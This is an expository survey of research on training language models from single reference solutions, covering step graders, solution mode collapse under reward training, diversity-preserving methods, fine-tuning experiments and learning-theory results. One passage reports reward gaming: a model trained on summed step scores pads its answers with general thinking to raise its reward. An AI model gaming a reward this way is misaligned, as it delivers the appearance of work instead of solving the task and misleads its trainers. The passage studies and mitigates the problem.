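A *step grader*, or process reward model, is a network that scores each step of a solution for validity, given the problem and the earlier steps. In principle, it can give a high score to a valid step that no reference contains, so training could reward individual steps without relying on a single reference.

Its training labels can come from people, from another model, or from the results of continuing the solution. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the last kind as the chance of still reaching the correct answer:

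label of a step = share of continuations from that step that end correctly

Labeling each step by how often the model reaches a correct answer from it accepts any route that the model can finish. But a correct step that starts an unfamiliar route would get a low label if the model usually fails to complete that route.

Some graders reject many correct steps. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), the grader Skywork-PRM-7B recognised 93.0% of wrong steps but only 22.7% of correct ones. Graders also did better on some patterns of reasoning than on others, which the paper links to gaps in their training data. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) found that reordering steps in a valid way changed some graders' scores, though the scores of correct solutions stayed broadly the same.

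Graders make similar mistakes on whole proofs. One grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gave almost no credit to a valid proof because the author had first tried something else and failed. It also treated a valid coordinate solution as largely unjustified because one point was mislabelled. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a stricter system on 21 proofs. The system caught all 10 invalid proofs but accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones. The other three relied on unstated conventions.

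Yet many graders make the opposite mistake and accept wrong work. *Socratic-PRMBench* found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 90.8% of correct steps but recognised only 42.9% of wrong ones. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a grader trained on human labels accepted about 79% of proofs when only 30% were correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes this partly to the training data, where even failed solutions contain many correct steps before the first serious error.

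These figures show that graders reject valid work, but not whether they reject it because its steps are unusual. To test that directly, someone would still need to compare how often a grader rejects common and rare valid proofs of the same theorem.

Rewarding individual steps also causes problems. When a model learns to maximise the sum of its step scores, it can raise its total by adding steps that the grader scores highly. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that produced more and more general thinking and less solving. Rewarding the lowest step score instead of the sum removes the incentive for padding, and checking the outcome as well gives further protection. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many kinds of step reward on its logic and algebra tasks and found none that worked.

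Reference solutions are still useful to graders as long as other correct solutions are accepted too. The grading instructions in *QED-Nano* (2026) call the reference "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity". *RefGrader* (2025) gave the grader several candidate solutions, which substantially improved the grading. A grader can then compare an unusual attempt with the solution closest to it, much as MinLoss does in training.

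### Why training settles on one solution

The expected reward *J* is the same however a model divides its probability among valid answers, but training to increase *J* still favours the valid answer that starts with the highest probability. In the walker example, north gets a push of +0.10 and east gets +0.06, because the push is proportional to the current probability. If training continues in very small steps with the exact gradient until south falls to 1%, north rises from 50% to 78% and east drops from 30% to 21%.

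Researchers disagree about the cause. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) observed that training rarely reinforced improbable correct answers and attributed this to the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward is enough by itself. The walker example supports the second view, since north pulls ahead there without any sampling noise or optimiser effects. Both causes could contribute in a real model.

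To measure the effect, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built tasks with a checker that reports which solution an answer represents. They include colouring a graph, writing short programs and reaching a target number by arithmetic. If *q_c* is the share of correct answers that use solution *c*, their measure of variety is

variety = 1 − Σ *q_c*²

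In the walker example, the chance that two correct answers use different solutions falls from 0.47 to 0.33 as accuracy rises from 80% to 99%.

The same thing happened when d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three reward methods on five kinds of task. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the programming tasks, the model could initially solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. That number fell to 22 after the kind of training that reduced it most.

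Larger models also gave very uniform answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in all 1,024 attempts at a set of graph-colouring problems, but eight attempts at a problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. In the programming tasks, 512 attempts per problem found between one and four of several hundred possible results. There is no measurement of this model before its reward training, so other parts of its training may be responsible for the uniformity.

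Many studies measure *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that reward-trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models solved more problems with many. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-14B. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while the share solved within 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

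Pass@k also doesn't measure variety, because a model that always colours a graph in the same correct way has a perfect pass@k on that graph. A fall in pass@k means the model has lost the only approaches that worked on some problems, which matters more than losing a second correct answer.

### Keeping several solutions alive

One remedy is to train on pass@k directly and reward a set of *k* attempts if any of them succeeds. Bunel and colleagues' reward for the best of several programs was an early form of this. If *P* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, then

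pass@k = 1 − (1 − *P*)^*k*

gradient of pass@k = *k*(1 − *P*)^(*k*−1) × gradient of *P*

With *k* = 4, the factor in front is about 2.9 for a problem with a 10% success rate, but only 0.03 at 80%. Training therefore shifts toward problems the model rarely solves, and the model has less time to collapse onto one answer for problems it already solves. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that this preserves variety and increases the number of problems solved.

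But for a single problem the gradient points in the same direction as before, so north still gains on east, but more slowly. The method also can't create a signal where there is none. When Qu and colleagues used it on their hard problems, raising *k* made the results worse.

Other methods change how much each correct answer counts. *Rewarding the Unlikely* cuts the reward for a correct answer by up to a quarter if the answer was among the most probable in its group. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides the reward by the answer's probability. With exact probabilities, this cancels the *p*(*y*) in the policy gradient and gives the gradient of the summed cross-entropy over all valid answers. This favours an even split of probability among the valid answers, which is harmless here because a language model writes one token at a time.

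A bonus for variety must also depend on correctness. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) found that when wrong answers could also earn the bonus, the model wrote longer and longer answers to collect it, and its test results got much worse.

None of these methods can reinforce a solution that the model has stopped producing. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore store one example of each correct solution when it first appears, and keep training on all of them with equal weight. Averaged over the five kinds of task, a small model trained this way solved 90% more problems within eight attempts than one trained with an ordinary reward. It also spread its correct answers over 1.9 times as many solutions, by a measure that gives less weight to rarely used solutions.

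The stored examples include only solutions the model has found, and the lists of valid answers that networks generated for mazes and Sudokus had the same limitation. On harder graph-colouring problems, the method raised the effective number of solutions from 1.04 to 1.55, so most correct answers to a given problem still used the same colouring.

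## Does fine-tuning a language model on one written solution cause the same trouble?

Developers often teach language models to reason by *supervised fine-tuning*, which continues the training of an existing model on problems paired with written solutions. Each problem usually comes with one solution, from a person or from another model (the teacher). This is fixed-trace supervision, because the model has to predict every token of that solution in turn. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, write the loss for one solution as

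loss = −Σ ln *p*(token *t*, given the problem and the solution's earlier tokens)

### One equation, two methods

Suppose the problem is to solve *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0. The written solution begins "Factor the left side" and continues with (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) = 0, so *x* is 2 or 3. A solution that begins "Apply the quadratic formula" gets the same answers from *x* = (5 ± 1)/2. The table shows how training changes the model's scores for possible first words, assuming each word is one token and "Apply" initially scores higher than "Factor".

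| First word | Probability | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| "Factor" (the written solution) | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| "Apply" (also correct) | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Words that lead nowhere | 0.05 | −0.05 |

As with the walker, the correct alternative gets the hardest push down. The loss for this word is −ln 0.25, or 1.39.

After the first word, the model no longer has to split its probability between the two methods. It receives "Factor" as input when it predicts the second word, even if it would have chosen "Apply" itself, and every later prediction also follows from the written solution so far. If the model gives each of the next 20 tokens a probability of 0.95, they add only about 1.03 to the loss. More than half of the total loss therefore comes from the first token, where the two methods diverge.

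This avoids the second penalty from the flow example, where the target no longer fitted the network's own earlier choice. But the model is trained only on factoring. If it begins its solution to a new problem with "Apply", it must rely mostly on what it learned about the formula before fine-tuning.

The loss also treats differences in wording like differences in method. If the reference solution begins "Factor the left side", training lowers the probability of starting with "We", even though "We can factor" begins the same method. In a solution of several thousand tokens, much of the loss may come from phrasing.

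### Why a pretrained model should suffer less

The small networks in the earlier sections, including Lehnert and colleagues' transformers, learned everything from their reference solutions. A pretrained language model has been trained on many solutions to similar problems, so it gives some probability to several methods before fine-tuning starts. It also generates one token at a time, so unlike a factorised model, it can keep these methods without mixing them.

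A dataset with one solution per problem can still show several methods for each type of problem. If 60% of the quadratic equations in the data are solved by factoring and 40% with the quadratic formula, the model can learn to use both methods. After many passes through the same data, though, it may instead memorise which solution belongs to which problem.

So we should expect fine-tuning to reduce variety more than correctness. When a model does get worse, though, the penalty on other valid solutions is only one possible cause. The solutions may be in a style the model would rarely produce, and training may then mostly teach it to copy that style. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern and uses written solutions only as temporary hints during reward training. The data may also cover too few problems or methods.

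To isolate the effect of the penalty, an experiment has to keep the problems, the number of examples and the author of the solutions the same, and vary only whether other valid answers also appear as targets.

### A board game with several best moves

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, ran an experiment of this kind with tic-tac-toe and three larger variants. A solver listed the best moves in each position, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on one of two data sets. Both had the same positions and number of examples. For a position with three moves tied for best, one data set repeated the solver's first-listed move three times, and the other included each move once.

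Training on a single move made the model more accurate, but it then played almost the same move every time. Some loss of variety is unavoidable when a model stops making bad moves, so Sha and colleagues worked out how much variety a model could keep at a given accuracy. If *k* of the *n* legal moves are best and the model picks one of them with probability *p*, its entropy can be at most

ceiling = *h*(*p*) + *p* log₂ *k* + (1 − *p*) log₂(*n* − *k*)

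where *h*(*p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. With two best moves out of five and an accuracy of 90%, the ceiling is 1.53 bits. A model that is always right can still have an entropy of 1 bit if it alternates evenly between the two best moves, but one that always plays the same move has an entropy of 0.

The models trained on a single move fell well below this ceiling. Most of the drop came in the first few passes through the data, often long before accuracy was high. Models trained on all the best moves stayed closer to the ceiling. This is good evidence that penalising valid alternatives reduces variety, since the positions and the amount of data were the same.

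There is no sign that the penalty reduced accuracy. When the models answered directly, those trained on all the best moves were often less accurate than those trained on only one. When they wrote out their reasoning first, the two groups were about equally accurate on positions from the training set. The single target was always the first move on the solver's list, so it may have been easier to learn, like the consistent paths in Shi and colleagues' mazes.

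### Three solutions per problem instead of one

Written mathematical solutions are much more complex than tic-tac-toe moves. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on either one or three solutions per problem, using 300 training examples in both cases. The solutions came from a public collection that has 16 for each problem.

They also developed a way to find solutions that differ in method. A language model summarises each solution in three to five steps, and an embedding model turns each step into a list of numbers. The method then matches each step of the shorter summary to the most similar step of the longer one and averages the distances between matched steps. In a test on 100 problems, the pair of solutions with the greatest average distance used different strategies 53% of the time, compared with 27% for random pairs.

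The table gives results on the hardest level of MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

| Training set | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random problems, one random solution each | 49.3% | 77.4% |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 49.1% | 77.2% |
| 100 random problems, three varied solutions each | 50.9% | 77.4% |
| 100 selected problems, three random solutions each | 49.8% | 78.4% |
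| 100 selected problems, three varied solutions each | 52.6% | 79.3% |

Simply adding solutions made no difference. The gap between the first two rows is only one problem in one of the four test runs. Ju and colleagues had earlier found that for 58% of the problems in their filtered collection, all the solutions followed essentially the same strategy, which may explain the result. Three random solutions to a problem are therefore often versions of one method, and including all three leaves room for two fewer problems.

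The gains came from selecting problems with unusually varied solutions, and then selecting the most varied of those solutions. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts, averaged over three benchmarks, was 2.8 points higher with the full method than in the first row. Some or all of this gain may come from the selected problems being better training material, rather than from the extra solutions. Training on one solution per problem, with problems selected in the same way, would show how much the extra solutions contribute.

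### When the whole data set is narrow

In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) got larger effects by varying the methods across the whole data set. They selected two sets of equal size from the same pool of correct solutions, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and the other with similar sequences. They fine-tuned a model on each set and then gave both models the same reward training.

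OLMo3-7B scored 16.9 points higher when fine-tuned on the varied set than on the other set, measured on puzzle types absent from the fine-tuning data and counting a puzzle as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. In a larger comparison over all the puzzles, the model trained on the varied set solved 1,133 puzzles that the other model missed, while the reverse was true of 53. Each result comes from a single training run.

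Differences in style between teachers can't explain all of this. In another experiment, one model wrote every solution in the pool, and the varied selection still gained 3.4 to 6.2 points on average across ten mathematics benchmarks.

The benefit may come from having more problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, since reward training needs both right and wrong attempts at a problem. Just before reward training began, the model trained on varied data was slightly less accurate than the other model, but it produced both kinds of attempt on 35 of 64 mathematics training problems, compared with 30 for the other. A difference of five problems is weak evidence for this explanation.

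Zhang and colleagues' comparison concerns the breadth of the data more than the penalty on alternative solutions. They deliberately made the similar set narrow, whereas an ordinary data set with one solution per problem can contain many methods. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also suggests that breadth matters. It followed two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, that were fine-tuned on different data. Think had lost most of its variety by the end of fine-tuning, while Instruct kept more and lost it during reward training.

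Fine-tuning often makes a language model's answers less varied. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on general instructions and compared many answers to the same prompts. On one set of short writing prompts, Mistral-12B's quality score rose from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5, but the overlap between its answers rose from 12.7 to 44.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The other models changed in the same way, except for Qwen3-8B on one of the two writing tests.

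Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the problem to models failing to learn rare patterns in the new data and losing what they learned before. To fix this, they compute the loss from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. If two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, squaring them and rescaling so they sum to 1 gives 0.988 and 0.012. When the first option is the target, the push against the second shrinks from 0.1 to 0.012, so training pushes much less once the model is fairly confident. The new loss also gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly.

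With this loss, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 38.6% of one set of mathematics problems at least once, up from 30.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. It didn't become more reliable, as its average success rate stayed about the same, at 14.7% compared with 15.1%. These results support the idea that ordinary fine-tuning makes models overconfident. They don't isolate the effect of penalizing valid alternatives, because softening the loss also weakens the pressure on the model to copy the solution's style and forget what it already knew.

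### The teacher's way of reasoning

Two data sets can each have one correct solution per problem and still produce very different student models. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems from two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. They kept only solutions with a correct final answer and fine-tuned four student models on each teacher's solutions.

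Every student did better with gpt-oss-120b as its teacher. The average advantage across five benchmarks was about 5 points for three students and 21 points for Llama3.1-8B, which scored 50.5% with gpt-oss-120b and 29.5% with the other teacher. Longer training and more room for long answers didn't close the gap.

Training on either data set penalised departures from a single solution, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that it comes from how the teachers reason. In DeepSeek-R1's solutions, 33.3% of the steps proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5% in gpt-oss-120b's. DeepSeek-R1 also moved to another idea without working out the last one more often, and the students trained on its solutions learned to do the same.

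To test the explanation, Li and colleagues removed the 10% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions with the highest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose by 3.6 points when it was allowed long answers. Removing the longest 20% instead lowered the score by 6.5 points, so the benefit didn't come from shorter solutions.

The student learned better from gpt-oss-120b's solutions than from DeepSeek-R1's, even though gpt-oss-120b's were harder for it to predict. The training loss settled at about 0.6 on gpt-oss-120b's solutions and 0.2 to 0.3 on DeepSeek-R1's. Much of that gap came from routine tokens, such as simple arithmetic, which made up more of DeepSeek-R1's text. A low loss can therefore mean that a solution contains a lot of easy text, and it is weak evidence that the student is learning to reason.

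### Adjusting imitation to the model's own attempts

Miao and colleagues' method, RASFT, imitates the written solution less closely on problems that the model can already solve. For a selected part of the training data, it works like this:

1. The model attempts the problem several times, and a program checks the final answers.
2. The share of correct attempts, ζ, sets the weight of the written solution: weight = *W*min + (1 − ζ)(*W*max − *W*min).
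3. The model trains on the written solution and on its own correct attempts, each of which has a fixed weight. The weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

If every attempt at the quadratic equation fails, the model trains only on the written solution, which uses factoring. If some attempts succeed with the quadratic formula, they become targets too, and factoring gets less weight.

RASFT also multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token, an idea from an earlier method called DFT. In the equation example, "Factor" has a probability of 0.25, so the push toward it falls from 0.75 to 0.19, and the push against "Apply" falls from 0.70 to 0.18. A final factor limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

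The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.5% |
| RASFT without the token weights | 14.4% |
| DFT | 24.2% |
| RASFT without the model's own attempts | 25.1% |
| RASFT with equal weights for all solutions | 25.5% |
| Full RASFT | 27.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on MATH-500 from 23.2% to 40.7% but lowered it on four of the five other benchmarks. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from the token weights. These weaken the training signal wherever the model would have written something else, so they could be reducing the trouble caused by a difference in method or just in wording.

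The benefit of the model's own attempts is ambiguous in the same way, because they add other correct solutions and are also in the model's own style. The benefit was smaller for a larger model with 7 billion parameters, where full RASFT scored 32.3% and DFT 32.1%. More attempts didn't always help either, since accuracy was 29.3% with five per problem but 26.4% with nine. An experiment could separate the two explanations by training one model on the reference plus correct solutions by other authors, and another on the reference alone, rewritten in the model's own words.

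*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) presents DART, a method for finding training solutions to problems that a model fails at first. DART divides the failed attempt into steps and picks those where the model was uncertain, favoring early ones. It gives the model the correct final answer and prompts it for a different idea at each chosen step. The model then finishes the solution without seeing the answer, and DART keeps the solution if its final answer is correct.

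With up to eight new attempts per problem, DART solved 2,971 of 6,200 hard problems, while ordinary sampling solved 2,168. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DART's solutions gave the best result in five of six comparisons. After one of these runs, the model solved 28.1% of recent problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, at least once in 33 attempts, compared with 23.1% after training on ordinary samples.

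This comparison doesn't test training on several solutions against training on one, despite the method's name. If the model solves a problem on the first attempt, DART keeps only that solution. Its training sets also covered more of the hard problems and contained more solutions than those from ordinary sampling, so the advantage may well come from having examples of harder problems. Aichberger and colleagues also trained only once per method and chose the checkpoint that did best on the test problems.

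### Repeating a few solutions many times

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that training repeatedly on a few fixed solutions works very well. If penalising alternative solutions did serious damage, this should be one of the worst ways to train. They gave each model 51,200 training updates on long written solutions and varied only the number of different examples. The table shows averages for Olmo3-7B on two years of AIME problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

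| Passes through the data | Different examples | Training tokens predicted correctly | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 40.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 63.8% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 73.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 71.5% |

The models in the last two rows could predict every token of their training examples, yet they solved far more problems, whether we count the average per attempt or the problems solved at least once in several attempts. Memorising one solution per problem evidently didn't stop them from solving new problems.

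Part of the reason is that the models learned to finish their answers. After one pass over the large data set, the model ended only 24% of its answers before running out of space, compared with 89% after 32 passes over the smaller one. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the models were learning a way of working more than particular methods. Too many passes hurt the smaller Qwen3-4B, which did best with 8, at 29.1%, and fell to 12.4% with 128.

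Both the large and the small data sets have fixed targets, so these results don't show whether several solutions per problem would have been better still. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) directly compares training on one solution per problem with training on several. Sheikh fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on correct solutions that it had written itself, which rules out differences in style. Each model trained on 4,480 examples, counting repeats. One trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, another on the same 579 problems equally often but with a new solution each time, and a third on 4,480 problems once each.

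Sheikh then continued training on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The table shows accuracy on 221 competition-style problems when the model had to reason before answering.

| First stage of training | Accuracy after it | Accuracy after the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Same solutions repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% |
| Same problems, new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| New problem each time | 94.6% | 94.8% |

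Repeating one solution had done no visible harm right after the first stage, but the model could already solve most of these problems, so there was little room for a difference. The harm appeared only with further training. The middle row shows that repeating the texts caused it, since that model had seen just as few problems.

This is the cleanest comparison of training on one written solution with training on several, but the later drop in accuracy may have little to do with the model losing alternative solutions. Sheikh trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. Repetition made the adapter's weights larger, so later updates changed the model 1.6 times as much. Merging the adapter into the original weights and starting a new one prevented the drop in this test. Five updates of reasoning training also restored nearly all the lost accuracy,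 so the model hadn't forgotten how to solve the problems.

In a harsher version of the second stage, the model trained on repeated solutions lost 12.6 to 61.1 points more than the one that saw a new problem each time, depending on the run and the problems used. New solutions didn't have the same benefit for a synthetic skill that the base model lacked. Repetition mainly made that skill harder to learn, and the model that had seen a new solution each time lost the most in later training.

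## How much can be learned in theory from one correct answer per question?

Fine-tuning experiments show how well particular models learn from one written solution per problem. Learning theorists study what any learner could achieve with such data, including whether some tasks are impossible to learn from any number of examples. Their results depend on what the learner knows about the task in advance and on whether it is shown one correct answer, shown all of them, or told only whether its own answer was right.

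Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study a learner that trains on *m* questions, each with one answer from a demonstrator, who can be a person or a program. The learner then answers new questions of the same kind. Any correct answer counts, even one the demonstrator would never give. The learner succeeds if its accuracy is at most ε below the demonstrator's, and the number of examples it needs for this is its *sample complexity*.

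Learning to give a correct answer can be much easier than learning to give each answer as often as the demonstrator does, which is what minimizes the cross-entropy loss. Joshi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every answer to every question is correct, so a learner can get everything right without any examples. But if the demonstrator picks one answer to each question arbitrarily, and there are many more questions than examples, no learner can match those picks on new questions.

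### A simple demonstrator or a simple rule

Examples are useful for new questions only if the learner assumes something about where the answers come from. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator is simple. The learner has a list Π of possible demonstrators, each with its own probabilities for the answers to every question, and the real one is on the list. It can then use *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the candidate that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. This is the same as choosing the candidate with the lowest cross-entropy loss. If the demonstrator is always correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

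error ≤ 6 ln(2|Π|/δ) / *m*

where |Π| is the length of the list. Maximum likelihood therefore works well if the list is short.

Joshi and colleagues instead assume that correctness is simple. Their learner has a list *R* of possible rules, each of which determines the correct answers to every question, and one of these rules is true. When the demonstrator is always correct, this assumption is weaker than assuming a short list of possible demonstrators. Any list of demonstrators can be turned into a list of rules at most as long, by counting an answer as correct if the demonstrator ever gives it. But a short list of rules can correspond to a very long list of demonstrators. If a single rule allows two answers to each of 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to pick one answer per question, and each is a possible demonstrator. In mathematics, this is like assuming that the standard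 for valid proofs is simple, rather than that there is a simple description of which proof each author would write.

### How maximum likelihood can choose the wrong answers

Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail when only the rule is simple. One of their examples has a single question with 20 possible answers and two possible rules. The answer *y*\* is the only one that both rules accept.

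| | Rule A (false) | Rule B (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | *y*\* and 9 others | *y*\* and 10 others |
| Probability of *y*\* if the learner picks evenly | 1/10 | 1/11 |
| Loss per demonstration | 2.30 | 2.40 |

The learner has one candidate policy for each rule, and each policy picks evenly among the answers its rule accepts. The demonstrator always answers *y*\*. Rule A's policy gives *y*\* a slightly higher probability than rule B's does because rule A accepts fewer answers, so maximum likelihood selects rule A's policy. The learner then answers *y*\* 10% of the time and gives a wrong answer the other 90%. More data strengthens the preference, and after 100 demonstrations rule A's policy has a likelihood about 13,800 times as high as rule B's. A learner that copied the demonstrated answer would always be right.

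The learner fails here because it can only choose between two even splits. A network that could give *y*\* any probability would learn to give it probability 1.

Another example removes this restriction. Each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and only 0 is correct. The learner also considers a rule that accepts both. Every demonstration is 0, so maximum likelihood requires the answer 0 on the training questions but allows any answer on the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and 1,000 demonstrations. A policy that answers 0 on the training questions and 1 on all others maximizes the likelihood, yet it is wrong at least 90% of the time. A policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood and is never wrong.

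A real network would probably answer 0 to the new questions too, because it generalises by giving similar outputs for similar inputs. But the likelihood doesn't guarantee this.

### A learner that hedges between rules

In both examples, one answer is correct under every rule that fits the data, so the learner can safely choose it. Often no such answer exists. The learner could then pick the answer that most of the rules that fit the data accept, but a learner that uses this majority vote can learn very slowly.

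Suppose there are 50 questions, each with possible answers 0 and 1, and the true rule accepts only 1. The list also contains 100 other rules. Each of these accepts both answers on every question but one, where it accepts only 0, and each question is the exception for two rules. On every new question, all the remaining rules except the true one accept 0, while all but two accept 1. The majority vote therefore picks 0, which is wrong, and the demonstration eliminates only the two rules that reject 1. The learner gets all 50 questions wrong.

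Joshi and colleagues' learner gives each rule a weight instead:

1. Every rule starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each question, the learner adds up the weights of the rules that accept each answer, and gives the answer with the highest total.
3. It then sees the demonstrated answer and sets the weight of every rule that rejects this answer to 0.
4. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own.
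5. It leaves the other weights unchanged and moves on to the next question.

The learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct, so as a precaution it doubles the weights of some rules under which that answer would be wrong. In the example with 50 questions, the true rule's weight doubles with each mistake. After two mistakes it reaches 4, which is enough to make the learner answer 1 from then on. The learner therefore makes at most two mistakes instead of 50.

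In general, the learner makes at most log₂|*R*| mistakes, where |*R*| is the number of rules. The total weight starts at |*R*| and never grows, so no single rule can weigh more than |*R*|. The total never grows because the learner's answer has at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one. If we leave out the rules that accept both answers, the learner therefore removes at least as much weight as it adds by doubling. The true rule never loses its weight and weighs 2^*M* after *M* mistakes, so 2^*M* ≤ |*R*|.

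To answer new questions after training, the learner saves its weights before each of the *m* examples and uses one of the saved versions at random. If the demonstrations are all correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (16 ln|*R*| + 12 ln(2/δ)) / *m*

For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, this requires about 15,500 examples for a thousand rules and 26,500 for a million. The bound doesn't depend on how many correct answers each question has.

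The obstacle is computation, because a straightforward program has to store a weight for every rule, and a network with only ten 32-bit parameters could represent up to 2³²⁰ rules. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models as an open problem.

### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

If some demonstrations are wrong, the learner can't discard a rule because of a single conflict. A version of Joshi and colleagues' method only lowers the rule's weight, but the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove that a learner that gives one answer per question can't avoid the 1/ε² growth in the worst case, but a learner that gives two or more can if it gets credit for the best of them.

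Suppose a question has two possible answers, *a* and *b*, and only one is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct one with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 52% for ε = 0.01. To come within one percentage point of the demonstrator, the learner has to be right at least 51% of the time. Guessing gives only 50%, so the learner has to work out which answer the demonstrator gives more often. With 2,500 demonstrations, the observed share of correct answers has a standard error of one percentage point, and the more common answer is the correct one about 98% of the time. For ε = 0.001, the demonstrator's advantage over guessing is ten times smaller, and the learner needs 100 times as many demonstrations for the same confidence. A learner that can give two answers needs no demonstrations, because it can give both *a* and *b* and always include the correct one.

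With more possible answers, the learner can't give all of them, so it needs data to choose which to include. Chakraborty and Ma show that with *k* ≥ 2 answers per question and *N* possible rules, the number of demonstrations it needs in the worst case is proportional to

(1/ε) × (ln *N* / ln *k* + ln(1/δ))

however bad the demonstrator is. The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε comes with the second answer. Further answers reduce only the term for the number of rules, so going from 2 answers to 16 divides that term by four.

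Their learner is similar to the one that doubles weights. It chooses its answers one by one, always picking the answer with the most weight among rules that reject all its earlier choices. It then multiplies a rule's weight by 1 + *k*/4 if the rule accepts the demonstrated answer but none of the learner's, and by 3/4 if the opposite is true. No weight reaches zero, so one bad demonstration can't eliminate the true rule.

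A stricter test requires the same learner to match the demonstrator under every rule on the list at once. The sample complexity still grows as 1/ε, but when ε is small compared with 1/*k*, answers beyond the second no longer reduce the term for the number of rules.

Giving several answers also means that someone else has to choose between them. In the example with *a* and *b*, the learner has not learned which answer is correct. A validity check could identify it, but a user without one would still have to guess. Chakraborty and Ma don't analyse what happens when the check is sometimes wrong.

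### One correct answer, all of them, or a yes-or-no check

So far, the learner has seen only demonstrations. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, compare them with two other kinds of feedback. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and means that the learner's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The class of possible rules, *H*, can be infinite, but each question has at most ℓ correct answers. For each training question, the learner gets one of the following:

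- the *full set* of correct answers
- *bandit feedback*, where it proposes one answer and finds out whether that answer is correct
- a *demonstration*, which is one correct answer of the demonstrator's choice

Whether the learner can succeed depends on how often no single answer is correct under every possible rule. Suppose the valid set for each question is either {1, 2} or {1, 3}. Then 1 is always correct, and there is nothing to learn. If {2, 3} is also possible, the three sets have no answer in common, so any answer could be wrong. The *generalised Natarajan dimension*, *d*(*H*), is the largest number of questions that can each have possible valid sets with no answer in common, where every combination of these sets across the questions occurs under some rule in *H*.

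When the number of possible answers is finite, Hanneke and colleagues prove that:

- *H* is learnable from full sets if and only if *d*(*H*) is finite, and the same condition applies to bandit feedback.
- *H* is learnable from demonstrations if and only if *d*(*I*) is finite, where *I* contains every rule made by taking up to ℓ + 1 rules from *H* and keeping only the answers they all accept.

The condition for demonstrations is stricter because a demonstrator might show only answers that are correct under several rules. The learner then can't tell these rules apart, so it has to find answers that are correct under all of them.

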